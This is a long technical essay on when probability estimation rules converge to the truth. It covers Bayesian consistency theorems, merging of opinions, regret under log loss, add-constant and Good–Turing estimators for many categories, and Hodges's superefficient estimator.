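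The same thing happens when chance is involved. If a source repeats its last outcome with probability 0.9, the frequency of heads converges to 1/2, but the chance of heads on the next toss is always 0.9 or 0.1. The straight rule's error therefore tends to 0.4.

Add-constant rules cannot detect such patterns, because they use only the counts. After a million outcomes of the alternating sequence, the posterior from a flat prior has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0005. The flat prior has every fixed chance in its support, but it gives no probability to a source whose next outcome depends on the previous one. The true source is again outside the prior's support, and this time the estimate of p does not reveal this, because the frequency is 1/2.

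Suppose the tosses are independent but the chance of heads rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 over 1,000 tosses. The expected frequency in the whole record is 0.5, so the straight rule lags 0.3 behind the current chance. A rule that uses only the last 100 tosses lags by 0.03, with a random error of about 0.04. If the chance then stays at 0.8, the straight rule converges to it, but needs 30,000 tosses in all to reduce the lag to 0.01.

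The 100-toss rule is not consistent. Because it uses only the latest 100 tosses, its typical error for a fair coin stays at 0.05 however long the record. The rule that uses the more recent half of the record is consistent for a fixed chance, but its estimate lags the true chance by 0.15 at the end of the drift. Someone who thinks the chance may change has good reason to prefer the inconsistent rule.

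No prior can include every possible source, even in theory, as de Heide (2021) points out in *Bayesian learning*. De Heide examines what happens when an observer adds hypotheses along the way. Suppose that after ten tosses of a fair coin somebody proposes that this exact record was bound to happen and that the next toss will be heads. The record has a probability of 1 under this hypothesis and 1/1,024 under a fair coin, so a prior of 1% becomes a posterior of 91%. If the next toss lands tails, a similar hypothesis can replace this one, and the forecasts may never settle at 0.5. De Heide proposes giving a new hypothesis no credit for fitting old evidence and limiting its prior. This preserves a version of the convergence guarantee once the true hypothesis is included.

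### Doob's theorem

A theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1949 seems to remove these worries. According to *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018), if the true parameter is drawn from the prior and independent observations are then generated from it, the posterior concentrates on the true parameter with probability 1.

The reasoning is simple for a coin. As with the Laplace rule's estimates earlier, a Bayesian's current probability that p lies in some interval is an average of its possible values after the next toss. Mathematicians call a process with this property, such as a gambler's money in a series of fair bets, a martingale. A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1. An endless record of tosses also determines p, as the limiting frequency, so the Bayesian's probability must converge to 1 if p is in the interval and to 0 if it is not. The theorem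 does not apply to questions that an endless record of tosses cannot settle, such as whether the coin is a nickel or a dime.

In the theorem, "with probability 1" means with probability 1 under the observer's own prior. Someone who believes that p is either 0.4 or 0.6 meets the theorem's conditions and is certain in advance of converging to the true value. If p has any other value, the estimate does not converge to it, but the prior gives those values a total probability of zero. If a prior puts all its probability on a single value, the theorem holds only "in a trivial sense" (*Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, 2022).

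How much this matters depends on how the parameter came about. Freedman (1963), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, considered Doob's result completely satisfactory if nature selects the parameter by a random mechanism whose law we know, as with coins from a factory that keeps good records of them. But if the parameter is fixed and unknown, and we chose the prior to make the calculations easy, we need to know for which values the estimate fails. With a flat prior on a coin's bias, Doob's theorem alone allows failure on a set of biases with zero total length. We need Freedman's support condition to show that there are no failures.

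### Infinitely many categories

When a process has infinitely many possible outcomes, having the truth in the prior's support no longer guarantees convergence to it. Freedman showed that for any two hypotheses about such a process, there is a prior that has the first in its support but leads the observer to the second when the first is true.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a process produces 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. The prior puts half its weight on a wrong hypothesis, W, which gives these numbers the probabilities 1/3, 2/9, 4/27 and so on. The other half is spread over an infinite list of near-copies of the truth. Copy m gives the numbers up to m their true probabilities and gives all the remaining probability to m+1, so larger numbers are impossible under it. Copies far enough down the list are as close to the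 truth as we like, so the truth is in the prior's support. But the weights of the copies shrink extremely fast, in proportion to exp(−4^m).

Any number above m+1 permanently rules out copy m, and every number eventually appears. After 1,000 observations the largest number is typically about 10, so only copies from about the ninth onwards survive, and their prior weight is around exp(−262,000). The data favour the truth over W by a factor of about exp(118), far too little to compensate. As n grows, the evidence against W grows in proportion to n, while the prior weight of the surviving copies shrinks roughly as exp(−n²/4). The posterior therefore concentrates on W, and the estimated probability of a 1 converges to 1/3.

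If a coin's p is strictly between 0 and 1, biases close to the truth explain the data almost as well as the truth does, so the posterior cannot rule them all out. In the construction, every near-copy of the truth gives probability zero to outcomes that can happen, so its KL divergence from the truth is infinite. In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz gave a condition that excludes such priors. The prior must give positive probability to the set of hypotheses within any positive KL divergence of the truth, however small. The posterior then converges if statistical tests can also separate the truth from hypotheses that are not close to it.

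In one topological sense, most priors for these problems are inconsistent. Topologists call certain negligibly small sets meagre, and they call a property typical if the cases that lack it form a meagre set. Belot reports a 1965 theorem of Freedman's that the typical prior gives positive probability to every region of hypotheses but is consistent only on a meagre set of them. Consistent priors do exist for these problems, and some are closely related to natural generalisations of Carnap's rules.

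Bayes estimates can also be inconsistent without weights as unusual as exp(−4^m). *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) gives examples from a fairly natural problem, estimating a location when the shape of the distribution around it is unknown. The examples show that even the Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta prior from two categories to many, can produce inconsistent estimates if used too aggressively.

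Results of this kind persuaded many statisticians that Bayesian methods were unfit for frequentist purposes when the unknown is a whole distribution. Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, concludes more mildly that Doob's theorem may be all a Bayesian requires, but a frequentist demands more and must therefore restrict the choice of prior. Requiring consistency ruled out little in Lin's treatment of the coin, but it rules out most priors in these larger problems. Diaconis and Freedman argue that Bayesians should care about consistency too, and give an equivalent of it in terms of subjective belief.

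This seems right for anyone who adopts a prior for convenience. They may not know what the prior implies about categories far down an infinite list, and a proof of inconsistency can reveal an opinion they never meant to hold.

### Agreement is not truth

Leonard Savage and later Bayesians used convergence theorems to answer the charge that their theory is too subjective because it lets people start from almost any prior. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem on how opinions merge. If two people see the same evidence, and their priors agree about which events have probability zero, then both are certain that the largest difference between their probabilities, over all events the evidence could settle, will shrink to zero.

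Suppose two people both think that a coin's probability of heads, p, is either 0.4 or 0.6. One gives 0.4 a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, so their first estimates of p are 0.42 and 0.58. After nine heads in ten tosses, their estimates are 0.55 and 0.60. After 90 heads in 100, they agree on 0.6 to more than ten decimal places. If p is actually 0.9, they have agreed on the wrong value. Each was certain in advance that they would agree, but each had also ruled out 0.9.

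The same evidence can push people apart if their priors disagree about what is possible. Suppose two people each give a probability of 0.5 to the claim that a coin's probability of heads is exactly 0.3 or exactly 0.6, and spread the other 0.5 evenly over all values from 0 to 1. The first person puts all of the claim's 0.5 on 0.6, and the second puts it all on 0.3. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the first gives the claim a probability of 0.89 and the second less than one in ten million. If the true probability of heads is 0.6, then as the tosses continue, the first person's probability for the claim approaches 1 while the second's approaches 0.

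Their forecasts of the next toss nevertheless both converge to 0.6. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer defined this weaker kind of merging in 1994. It requires agreement only about the next outcome. *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2026) distinguishes it from the Blackwell–Dubins kind. Someone who uses a probability rule to forecast tosses may need no more agreement than this.

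Nielsen and Rush Stewart argue, in a chapter of Nielsen's *Essays on Learning and Induction* (2019), that nothing justifies assuming that people's priors agree about which events have probability zero. People do not agree about this, and rationality does not require them to. Relaxing the assumption even slightly allows people's opinions to polarise even when they share an endless stream of evidence. So the theorem answers the charge of subjectivity only for people who already agree about what is possible.

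### Do the theorems forbid humility?

Belot regards the convergence theorems as a liability for Bayesians. In his main example, an observer sees a sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time and must judge whether it eventually repeats the same block forever, as the binary expansion of a fraction does. Every finite record is compatible with both answers. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever the record so far, some continuation would bring the probability of repetition to at least 0.5 and another would bring it below 0.5.

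An adversary can defeat every open-minded prior:

1. Show the observer digits that raise the probability of repetition to at least 0.5.
2. Continue with other digits until it falls below 0.5.
3. Go back to the first step, and keep alternating forever.

Belot proves that an observer with an open-minded prior changes sides endlessly on typical sequences and never converges. An observer whose prior is not open-minded commits to one answer after some finite record, although both remain possible, and is therefore wrong about some sequences. So every prior fails on infinitely many sequences, yet assigns those sequences a total probability of zero.

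Belot accepts that non-Bayesian methods do no better on this problem. He objects that a Bayesian cannot adopt a method and also admit some chance that it will fail in the long run.

He makes the same complaint about forecasting. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a Bayesian who forecasts the probability of snow each day is certain of being calibrated. Calibration requires, among other things, that the average forecast match the share of snowy days, both on days with forecasts of at least 50% and on days with lower ones. But if it snows exactly on the days when the forecast is below 50%, any forecaster will be badly calibrated. For a forecaster who uses the Laplace rule, this produces the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, the same one that the rule could not predict earlier.

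Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018) dispute that typical sequences deserve any special weight. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, they call Belot's topological standard self-defeating because it requires extreme opinions about how frequencies behave in the limit. A topologically typical sequence of 0s and 1s has no limiting frequency, because its running frequency keeps returning close to both 0 and 1. Anyone who let typicality guide their probabilities would therefore have to be certain that no coin's frequency ever settles. This is a strong objection to the claim that failure is likely, although Belot can still reply that the failures exist and that the observer must ignore them.

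Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, also denies that topology constrains belief, but mainly objects to the use of infinite sequences, which nobody ever observes. If a prior gives every finite record positive probability, any finite record could begin a sequence on which the observer succeeds or one on which the observer fails. Huttegger therefore proposes using Andrey Kolmogorov's framework, which treats two events as the same if they differ only by a set of probability zero. In this framework the set of failures counts as empty, so convergence holds without exception.

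This works for Belot's example, but it also hides failures that anyone could notice. The prior split between 0.4 and 0.6 gives every finite record positive probability, so it meets Huttegger's condition. In the new framework it too converges without exception, because the event that the frequency tends to 0.9 has probability zero. Yet an observer who has seen 900 heads in 1,000 tosses and still estimates 0.6 has obviously gone wrong. Huttegger is right that no finite record logically excludes success, but a record can make success extremely improbable. He concludes that the value of convergence theorems "should not be overstated". His *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) uses a nonstandard theory of probability, with infinitely small and large numbers, that allows some modesty about reaching the truth in the limit.

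In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) accepts that humility can be rational and allows for it by giving up countable additivity. This axiom requires that the probabilities of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. The usual convergence theorems assume it, but some Bayesians, following Bruno de Finetti, require only that probabilities add up for finite lists.

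The evenly spread prior in the raven example breaks this axiom, since each place where a non-black raven might first appear has probability zero, but together they have probability 0.5. Someone with this prior can foresee staying at 0.5 forever if all ravens are black, and so gives a probability of 0.5 to never converging. Belot wanted Bayesians to be able to express this kind of humility. But Lin's requirement of convergence excludes the prior, and someone who holds it will never learn that all ravens are black.

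Elga's reply raises the question of which guarantees survive without countable additivity. In 2021 Nielsen published an answer for almost-uniform convergence. This strong form of convergence requires that for any small probability, say 1%, there is an exceptional event with a smaller probability. Outside that event, for every margin of error, one sample size must work for all sequences. With countable additivity, convergence with probability 1 implies almost-uniform convergence. Nielsen claimed that without the axiom, almost-uniform convergence holds exactly when two conditions do. Every event must be close in probability to one that finitely many observations can settle, and countable additivity must still hold for the time at which the probability of an event first passes a threshold.

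Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, disproved half of this. They constructed a probability that meets both conditions and converges with probability 1, but not almost uniformly. In Nielsen's proof, the exceptional event could depend on the margin of error, but the definition requires one event for all margins. With countable additivity, we can fix this by allowing 0.5% for the first margin, 0.25% for the next and so on, which keeps the probability of the combined event to at most 1%. Without it, these allowances don't limit the probability of the combined event. Some probabilities that are not countably additive still converge almost uniformly, but we don't yet have a complete account of which ones do.

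### Which failures count against a rule

No prior can include every possible source, so every Bayesian rule fails to converge for some sources. Whether such a failure is a reason to reject the rule depends on whether its user considers those sources serious possibilities.

Suppose a coin comes from a box known to hold only coins with biases of 0.4 and 0.6, in equal numbers. The prior split equally between these two values is then correct, although the estimate based on it is inconsistent for every other bias. After 100 tosses, that estimate has a squared-error risk of about 0.0006, a quarter of the straight rule's 0.0024. Rejecting it because it would fail for a coin with p = 0.9 would sacrifice this accuracy, even though the box contains no such coin.

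If the box might contain other coins, the inconsistency is a real fault, but a small change to the prior corrects it. Moving 0.1% of the prior to a flat distribution over all biases barely reduces accuracy when the bias is 0.4 or 0.6, and it brings the estimate close to 0.9 within about 100 tosses if that is the true probability.

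## Log loss, unseen outcomes and many categories

The straight rule converges for every coin, but it gives probability zero to any outcome that has not yet occurred. On a short record, it can therefore make the same mistake as a prior that leaves out the truth. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.01, the chance of no heads in 100 tosses is 0.99^100, or about 0.366. When that happens, the straight rule treats heads as impossible. The squared error of that estimate is only 0.0001, but the log loss when a head comes up is −ln 0, which is infinite.

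For any p strictly between 0 and 1, and any n, there is some chance that the first n tosses all land one way and the next lands the other. The straight rule's expected log loss is therefore infinite at every sample size, although the rule is consistent. For 100 tosses of the coin with p = 0.01, the straight rule had a lower squared-error risk than the KT and Laplace rules. If we measure risk by KL divergence, the KT rule's is 0.0033, the Laplace rule's is 0.0042 and the straight rule's is infinite. (These figures use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

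The straight rule's KL risk can be infinite even when an infinite loss is very unlikely. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the loss is infinite only if every toss landed the same way, which has a probability of about 2 in 10^301. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven, 2025) shows that if there are d possible outcomes and each has probability at least 32·ln(d/δ)/n, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule's KL divergence is at most a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/n. With δ = 0.05, the coin with p = 0.01 meets this condition after about 11,800 tosses. But the condition depends on the unknown probabilities, so nobody can check it from the record.

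Tiny pseudo-counts avoid infinite loss but can still make the risk large. Shang (2026), in *Instance-Specific Sharp Convergence Rate of the Add-λ Estimator via Feature Space Decomposition*, shows that as the pseudo-count λ shrinks to zero, the KL risk grows in proportion to log(1/λ) times the expected total probability of the outcomes missing from the sample. For this coin and 100 tosses, the missing probability averages 0.0037. Each tenfold cut in the pseudo-counts eventually adds about 0.0084 nats, which is twice the Laplace rule's total risk.

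Whether this matters depends on what the estimate is for. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) gives a case where log loss is the natural measure. A gambler bets an entire fortune on every race, dividing it among the horses in proportion to their estimated probabilities. If two gamblers start with equal fortunes and do this with different estimates, the logarithm of the ratio of their final fortunes equals the difference between their total log losses, whatever odds the bookmaker offers. A gambler who gives a horse probability zero loses everything if it wins. Log loss also suits data compression, because a file's compressed length is close to the total log loss, in bits, of the probabilities used to compress it.

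### Total loss over a sequence

The gambler's fortune depends on the total loss over a whole sequence, so comparing rules by that total makes sense. The usual benchmark is the fixed probability that would have done best in hindsight, which is the final frequency f = k/n. A rule's regret is its total log loss minus the benchmark's. Calculating it requires no assumption about how the sequence arose.

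Total log loss is minus the logarithm of the product of the probabilities that the rule gave to what happened. For the Laplace rule and the sequence heads, heads, tails, the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. Bhatt and Kim (2021), in *Sequential prediction under log-loss with side information*, give the general formula. With C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the Laplace rule gives a sequence with k heads the probability

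1/[(n+1) · C(n,k)].

The benchmark gives the same sequence probability f^k · (1−f)^(n−k). Dividing the second expression by the first and taking the logarithm gives the Laplace rule's regret:

ln(n+1) + ln[C(n,k) · f^k · (1−f)^(n−k)].

The expression in square brackets is the probability that a coin with bias f lands heads exactly k times in n tosses. It cannot exceed 1, so the regret is at most ln(n+1). If every toss lands the same way, the expression equals 1 and the regret is exactly ln(n+1), which is 6.9 nats at n = 1,000.

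The KT rule's formula is longer:

C(n,k) · C(2n,n)/[4^n · C(2n,2k)].

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that its regret is at most (1/2)ln n + ln 2, or 4.1 nats at n = 1,000. The table applies both formulas to sequences of 1,000 tosses.

| Tails in 1,000 tosses | Laplace rule's regret | KT rule's regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.91 | 4.03 |
| 10 | 4.84 | 3.68 |
| 100 | 3.74 | 3.68 |
| 200 | 3.45 | 3.68 |
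| 500 | 3.23 | 3.68 |

After 1,000 tosses, a gambler who uses the Laplace rule may have as little as 1/1,001 of the fortune of someone who bet the best fixed proportions from the start. With the KT rule, the worst case is about 1/56. The KT rule does better on lopsided sequences because its prior gives more weight to values of p near 0 and 1. The Laplace rule does better when the final frequency is between about 0.11 and 0.89, and at a frequency of 1/2 its advantage in a long sequence is about ln(π/2), or 0.45 nats. Someone who expects nearly fair coins therefore has reason to prefer the Laplace rule, even though its worst case is more severe.

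The KT rule's worst case is close to the smallest any rule can achieve, which is about 3.70 nats for 1,000 tosses. But *Alpha-NML Universal Predictors* (2022) notes that the relative gap closes very slowly as sequences lengthen. The KT rule's worst case is 13% above the minimum for ten tosses, 9% for a thousand and 5% for a million.

If we divide regret by the number of trials, the distinction disappears in the limit. After 1,000 tosses, the worst-case regret per toss is 0.0069 for the Laplace rule and 0.0040 for the KT rule, and both go to zero as n grows. *Compression-based methods for nonparametric density estimation, on-line prediction, regression and classification* shows that the average error of each rule also goes to zero for every source with independent, identically distributed trials. The bound for the KT rule is half the bound for the Laplace rule.

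However, requiring regret per trial to vanish is as permissive as requiring consistency. Suppose the million-trial rule, which gives 0.9 for the first million trials, follows the Laplace rule afterwards. On a record with 20% successes throughout, its log loss over the first million trials exceeds that of the best fixed probability by 1.36 nats per trial, or 1.36 million nats in total. A gambler who used it would lose nearly everything in the first few races. But the rule adds almost no regret after the switch, so its average regret still goes to zero.

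### More categories than observations

A coin has only two outcomes, and after a few dozen tosses most coins have shown both. Many prediction problems have thousands of outcomes. With d categories, an add-constant rule adds the same constant c to each count, so a category with N observations gets the estimate

(N+c)/(n+cd).

The constant c is still 1 for the Laplace rule and 1/2 for the KT rule, but the total pseudo-count is now cd, so even a small c can outweigh the data if there are enough categories.

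The Laplace rule's worst-case KL risk with n observations and d categories is exactly ln((n+d)/(n+1)). *Concentration Bounds for Discrete Distribution Estimation in KL Divergence* (Canonne, Sun and Suresh, 2023) gives this as an upper bound, and a source that always produces the same category reaches it. The rule gives that category probability (n+1)/(n+d), and the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of that probability. For a coin and ten tosses, the divergence is ln(12/11), or 0.087 nats. For 10,000 categories and 1,000 observations, the rule gives the category a 9% chance of occurring again after 1,000 occurrences in a row, and the divergence is ln(11,000/1,001), or 2.4 nats.

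The standard large-sample theory holds d fixed while n goes to infinity. In that limit, the straight rule's KL divergence multiplied by 2n behaves like a chi-squared variable with d−1 degrees of freedom, so the divergence averages about (d−1)/(2n). Orlitsky and Suresh (2015), in *Competitive Distribution Estimation*, report that the smallest achievable worst-case risk has the same form when n is much larger than d. For 10,000 categories and 1,000 observations, the formula gives 5.0 nats, but as we have just seen, the Laplace rule never does worse than 2.4. The formula doesn't apply here because it describes samples in which every category has turned up many times. With 10,000 equally likely categories, it takes about 122,000 observations to have a 95% chance of seeing each one even once. Van der Hoeven and colleagues' condition for the straight rule to be safe requires 3.9 million.

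In language, this problem persists however much text is collected. *Besting Good–Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025) considers bigrams, or pairs of adjacent words, in English. There are so many possible pairs that any collection of text lacks most of them. The paper gives "possible bigrams" as an example of a legitimate pair that is likely to be missing. The straight rule would assign every missing pair a probability of zero.

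Whether the Laplace rule is consistent also depends on which limit is taken. With the number of categories d fixed, it is consistent for every source. If d grows with the sample size n so that the two are always equal, the rule's worst-case risk is ln(2n/(n+1)), which rises towards ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Which limit is relevant to someone with 1,000 observations and 10,000 categories is a judgment about the problem, and the proof of consistency for fixed d doesn't help with it.

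### Guarantees for nearly every sample

A rule with a small risk can still do disastrously on a few samples. Someone who will see only one sample may prefer a bound that holds for all but a small fraction δ of samples. For a fixed source and a large enough n, the ideal bound is proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/n. In *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, Mourtada (2026; first version April 2025) shows that no rule can achieve this bound for all sources at a finite n.

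The obstacle is a category that happens not to appear. Take 10,000 categories, 1,000 observations and δ = 0.05.

1. In the first source, one category has probability 1. In the second, the same category has probability 0.997 and some other category has the remaining 0.003.
2. The second source produces 1,000 observations of the common category with probability 0.997^1000, which is about 0.05. The observer then cannot tell the two sources apart.
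3. To do well if the first source is the true one, a rule must keep the total probability of the unseen categories small, say 0.003.
4. It must also split that 0.003 among 9,999 categories, since nothing in the sample indicates which of them is the hidden one.
5. If the second source is the true one, the KL divergence is therefore 0.003 × ln 9,999, or 0.028 nats.

The factor ln 9,999 comes from not knowing which categories the missing probability belongs to, and Mourtada proves that it is unavoidable. The best possible bound for all sources is proportional to (d + ln d · ln(1/δ))/n. Van der Hoeven and colleagues independently obtained a bound whose first term is within a factor of ln ln d of the best possible.

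The Laplace rule does almost as well. Mourtada's bound for it is proportional to (d + ln(1/δ) · ln ln(1/δ))/n, which improves on the result of Canonne and colleagues. No rule can have a better bound of this kind if it ignores δ and also achieves an error of order d/n with reasonable probability. A rule that uses δ can do better by replacing the Laplace rule's constant of 1 with ln(1/δ)/d whenever that is larger. For a coin and δ = 0.001, this means adding about 3.5 heads and 3.5 tails. With 10,000 categories, the constant stays at 1 for any practical δ.

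These results show how the error scales but are much less informative about its size. The constant in Mourtada's bound for the Laplace rule is 110,000. For a coin, the rule's estimate always lies between 1/(n+2) and (n+1)/(n+2), so its KL divergence is at most ln(n+2). For δ = 0.01, Mourtada's bound is larger than this until n is about 87,000, so it gives no useful guarantee for smaller samples.

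Mourtada's other rule adds the constant D/d to each category's count, where D is the number of distinct categories seen so far, so the total pseudo-count is D instead of d. Suppose only 50 of 10,000 categories ever occur, all equally often, and we have 1,000 observations. The Laplace rule adds 10,000 pseudo-observations and has a KL risk of 2.37 nats. The KT rule adds 5,000 and has a risk of 1.79. The adapted rule adds about 50 and has a risk of 0.074. If the source instead spreads its probability over all the categories and the sample is large enough to include most of them, D is close to d and the rule behaves like the Laplace rule.

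The bound on the adapted rule's expected KL risk has small constants, so we can compare it with this example. It depends on two properties of the source. One, s, is roughly the number of categories that a sample of size n would show. The other, s°, is roughly the number whose probability is close to 1/n, and which might therefore easily have been missed. Apart from a technical change in the sample size used to calculate s°, the bound is

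[2.4s + 2s° · ln(ed/s°)]/(n+1).

The logarithmic penalty applies only to categories that the sample is at risk of missing. In the example, s is 50, s° is almost zero and the bound is 0.12, less than twice the actual risk. Mourtada also proves a version of the bound that holds for nearly every sample, but its constant is 121,000.

### Bounds for a particular source

With 10,000 categories and 1,000 observations, the Laplace rule's worst case is a source that always produces the same category. Most sources are more varied, and users would rather know the risk for their own kind of source. Shang's November 2026 paper gives that risk for every add-constant rule, sample size, number of categories and distribution.

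The method calculates a number R from the true probabilities and proves that the expected KL risk lies between R/14 and 12R. Write u for the probability c/(n+cd) that the rule gives to a category it has never seen, and m for the average estimate, (np+c)/(n+cd), of a category with probability p. The categories contribute to R as follows:

- A category with p no larger than u/4 contributes u. The rule is wasting probability on something that almost never happens.
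- Any other category contributes a bias, p·ln(p/m) + m − p, and a variance, np²(1−p)/[(np+c)(np+c+1)].
- If c is less than 1, each category of the second kind also contributes p(1−p)^n · ln(1+np/c), the cost of the category's failing to appear.

For the Laplace rule and the source with 50 active categories, the 9,950 empty categories contribute 0.90 to R, the bias 1.44 and the variance 0.04. R is 2.39, close to the true risk of 2.37. The theorem guarantees only that the risk is between 0.17 and 28.7, and the upper bound is useless here because the Laplace rule's risk can never exceed 2.4. The formula may well be much more accurate than the theorem guarantees, but one close result is not enough evidence to rely on that.

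Shang applies the result to Zipf distributions, in which the probability of the jth most common category is proportional to 1/j^α. City populations and earthquake sizes roughly follow this pattern. For any α greater than 1 and a large enough sample, the Laplace rule's risk on these common distributions is proportional to its worst case over all sources, ln((n+d)/(n+1)).

A smaller constant gives a much lower risk. If d is larger than about n^(1/α), the best total pseudo-count is of order n^(1/α), and the risk shrinks as n^(1/α − 1) · ln n. With α = 2 and as many categories as observations, the best total is of order √n, and its risk falls towards zero as ln n/√n. The Laplace rule's total is n in that case, and its risk does not approach zero.

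α is not known in advance, and Shang leaves open how to choose the constant from the data for every α. Mourtada's adapted rule seems to solve this problem for Zipf sources. When d is larger than n^(1/α), a sample from such a source contains on the order of n^(1/α) distinct categories, so the rule's total pseudo-count D has the right size. Mourtada's bound on the rule's risk also shrinks at the same rate as Shang's optimum. When d is smaller than n^(1/α), both results give a risk of order d/n.

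Shang's paper also implies that the KT and Laplace rules have the same KL risk up to constant factors, for every source and sample size, but the theorem allows the ratio of the two risks to be anywhere between 1/5,376 and 5,376. In a simulation by Orlitsky and Suresh with α = 1.5, 10,000 categories and between 10,000 and 50,000 observations, the Laplace rule's risk was about 1.7 to 2 times the KT rule's. The exact ratio for the source that produces only one category is similar, at 1.71 for 10,000 observations and 1.91 for 50,000. A factor of two would matter to a user choosing between the rules, but equality up to constants would not show it, much as equality in the limit does not.

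### Good–Turing and competitive estimation

The add-constant rules give every unseen category a share fixed by a constant, whatever the sample looks like. In 1953, I. J. Good published a different approach, based on his codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. It estimates the total probability of the unseen categories from F₁, the number of categories seen exactly once. If we remove one observation at random from a sample of n, the chance that its category does not appear among the rest is F₁/n, which is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next observation will be from a new category.

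The same argument works at every count. If F_r categories have r observations each, the Good–Turing estimate for each of them is

(r+1) · F_(r+1)/(n · F_r).

Suppose a text of 1,000 words contains 400 words that occur once and 80 that occur twice. The unseen words get a total probability of 0.4. Each word that occurred once gets 2 × 80/(1,000 × 400), or 0.0004, instead of its observed frequency of 0.001.

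The formula fails for common words. If the most frequent word occurs 60 times, no word occurs 61 times, so the formula estimates the most frequent word's probability as zero. In practice, people use the observed frequency for words whose counts are above some threshold and smooth the numbers F_r below it. Han and colleagues complain that the threshold and the smoothing are both somewhat arbitrary. For rare words, the estimator has a more relevant limiting guarantee than the usual one. *Strong Consistency of the Good-Turing Estimator* proves convergence in a formulation designed for rare symbols, where observed frequencies don't work.

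Orlitsky and Suresh explained why a version of the estimator does well on finite samples. They compared it with an oracle, an imaginary competitor that knows the list of true probabilities but not which category has which. If a source always produces the same thing, for example, the oracle knows that one category has probability 1 and learns which one from a single observation. The worst-case risk of any ordinary rule grows without limit as categories are added, but the estimator's extra risk compared with the oracle is at most of order 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, however many categories there are.

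Han and colleagues improve on this with a rule that estimates its prior from the data. The rule finds the distribution of category probabilities that makes the observed counts most likely, then uses it as the prior in Bayes's theorem. Its extra risk compared with the oracle is of order n^(−2/3), again apart from logarithmic factors, and no rule can achieve a better rate. They also prove that the usual Good–Turing estimator with a threshold cannot match this rate when there are many categories.

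The logarithmic factors in the upper bound include the fourteenth power of ln(nd), which is about 8 × 10^16 for 1,000 observations and 10,000 categories. The case for the new rule at any realistic sample size therefore depends on experiments. On English texts and US census data, the rule consistently had lower risk than the Good–Turing estimator, the Laplace rule and the KT rule.

A guarantee of being close to the oracle is also weak when the oracle's risk is tiny. Shang points out that for Zipf sources with α greater than 3, the risk of an add-constant rule with the best constant shrinks faster than n^(−2/3). With α = 4, for example, it shrinks as n^(−3/4) · ln n. The oracle does at least as well, so a rule whose risk exceeds the oracle's by an amount of order n^(−2/3) could eventually have many times the oracle's risk and still satisfy the guarantee.

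## Rules that look best in the limit and do badly in finite samples

Statisticians mostly use consistency to discard rules, not to choose among those that remain. According to the course text *Consistency*, the property has no direct value because every sample is finite. It is useful only as a rough guide, because consistent estimators tend to do decently on small samples, but each case still needs checking.

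Lucien Le Cam, one of the main architects of large-sample theory, went further, writing in a 1986 book that limit theorems are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n". He added that they can suggest an approach, but that we must then check how it performs on the case at hand. Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT*, quotes the passage and illustrates it with an estimator that returns 42 for every sample smaller than ten billion and the maximum-likelihood estimate otherwise. In large-sample theory, this estimator is equivalent to maximum likelihood, just as the million-trial rule is equivalent to the straight rule.

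In *Maximum Likelihood*, Le Cam (1990) describes a man named Paul who has 26 yearly records of a river's peak flood and must estimate the flood level that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded in a given year. Several standard curves fit the records well, but the estimate from one is 1.2 times that from another and 1.5 times that from a third. More data would help, and Le Cam reminds people who need asymptotic arguments to let the number of observations tend to infinity, but Paul gets only one observation a year.

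A limit is more informative if it compares the errors of two rules. Suppose a source produces numbers spread evenly between 0 and an unknown maximum. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the maximum is the largest number seen so far. Le Cam multiplies it by (n+2)/(n+1), which lowers the expected squared error at every sample size n. The original estimate's expected squared error is 2(n+1)/(n+2) times that of the corrected one, a ratio that is 1.83 at n = 10 and approaches 2 as n grows. Both estimates are consistent, but the limiting ratio distinguishes them and is already fairly accurate at n = 10. Fisher's criterion of efficiency relies on comparisons of this kind. In 1951 Joseph Hodges found an example in which such a comparison is badly misleading.

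### Hodges's estimator

Fisher thought that no estimator could have a smaller large-sample variance than the maximum-likelihood estimate, which for a coin is the straight rule. Vovk (2009), in *Superefficiency from the Vantage Point of Computability*, quotes an objection that Harold Hotelling sent Fisher in 1930. Someone who knew the true value could devise a system that gave it with arbitrarily small variance, and somebody who did not know it might happen to adopt the same system. Always answering 0.5 is such a system, but it is consistent only for a fair coin. Hodges's version is consistent everywhere. His example concerned the mean of a normal distribution. For a coin, the rule is:

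- If the observed frequency is within n^(−1/4) of 0.5, answer 0.5.
- Otherwise, answer the observed frequency.

The rule's estimate never differs from the observed frequency by more than n^(−1/4), which goes to zero as n grows. The rule therefore converges to the limiting frequency in every sequence that has one, and for independent tosses it converges uniformly in p.

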